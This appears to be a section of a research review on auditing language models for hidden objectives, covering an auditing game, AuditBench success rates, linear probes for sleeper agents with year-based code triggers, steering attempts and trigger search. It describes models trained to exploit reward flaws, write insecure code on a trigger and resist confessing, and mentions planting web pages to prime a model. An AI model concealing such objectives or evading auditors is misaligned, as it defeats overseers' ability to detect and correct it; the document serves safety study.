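An earlier auditing game is often cited as a success for white-box auditing. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how training rewards answers. They also trained the model to conceal this objective, which depended on facts it had learned from documents. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three teams found the objective.

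Motivated investigators can therefore uncover an objective that builds on earlier documents. But there were only one model and four teams, and no second game in which the model had learned a similar objective some other way, so we can't tell whether the documents helped the teams find it.

*AuditBench* comes closer to that comparison. For each of the 14 behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They trained others on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

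The models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations. The gap was widest when the document models were trained with the milder method and the conversation models with the stronger one. Averaged across all tools, audits of these document models succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the conversation models. This gap exaggerates the effect of the documents because the two groups also differed in how well they had learned to hide their behaviours. When both groups were trained with the milder method and the agent could only chat with them, it succeeded in 40.2% of audits of the document models and about 34% of audits of the conversation models.

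The kind of access made a much larger difference. White-box tools raised the success rate on the document models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but barely changed it on the models trained on conversations. They made the agent slightly worse at auditing both kinds of model after the stronger training against confessing. The best tool removed the chat format, had a helper model write the beginnings of many texts, and let the target continue them. With it, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the document models after the milder training and 82.6% after the stronger. On models trained on conversations with the stronger method, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

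A model trained on documents probably reveals its hidden behaviour when it continues plain text because it learned about the behaviour in that form. The training against confessing used conversations, so it may not have prevented these leaks. If planted web pages had a similar effect, priming would make a model easier to audit.

Planted pages would be harder to recover than these documents, though. The 40,000 documents came at the end of training and described the behaviour of the audited model. Web pages in a pre-training corpus would come before trillions of tokens of other text, and might describe a company or a loyal employee without mentioning the model. If a model continued a sentence about a lemonade maker with accurate details, an auditor would learn only that the company appeared in its training data. The most revealing evidence of a primed behaviour would be the link between the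 company and the assistant. In Kwon's proposal, fine-tuning on conversations creates that link, and that kind of training was the hardest to audit here.

### Probes for sleeper agents

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, published by Anthropic in April 2024, reported a striking early result for white-box detection. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave another. The researchers wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether a model was about to misbehave.

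They gave the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by the answer "yes" and once by "no". Subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other gave a direction, d. For any new prompt with activations a, the probe's score was the projection

score = a · d

The material used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, but several such questions produced probes with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt that sets off the behaviour scores higher than a random one that doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and with other triggers. It found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

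It is tempting to conclude that the model's existing concept of danger gave the backdoor away. Other results in the post make that doubtful. Questions about plain facts, with one true and one false answer, produced probes with an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. (An auditor could not have picked it out without already knowing which prompts were dangerous.)

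The researchers attributed the probes' success to the backdoor itself. In the middle layers, the activations for coding prompts that would trigger the backdoor were so far from the activations for those that wouldn't that many directions could separate the two groups. They warned that this gap might result from how they had inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it. Souly and colleagues note that the sleeper agents did not get their backdoors in pre-training. A backdoor that relied mostly on mechanisms the model already had might stand out less, but nobody has tested this by running the probes on a matched pair of models.

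Harabor, Ye and colleagues later tried to use the same directions to switch backdoors off. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), they added a direction to the activations of 16 backdoored models, with up to 8 billion parameters, while the models ran. Directions built from six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than random ones. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

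This makes it less likely that defenders can use a general concept such as danger against every backdoor. It does not overturn the 2024 result, because a direction can predict a behaviour without controlling it, and the models were different.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched in the opposite direction, assuming that the auditor already knows the harmful action and wants to find the condition that triggers it. They considered only meaningful conditions, such as a date, and excluded arbitrary strings. They learned changes to the activations that would produce the action, then looked for the most similar features in a sparse autoencoder. This kind of search should work especially well when the condition is a familiar concept, because the features provide a list of candidates. The methods recovered the condition in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.
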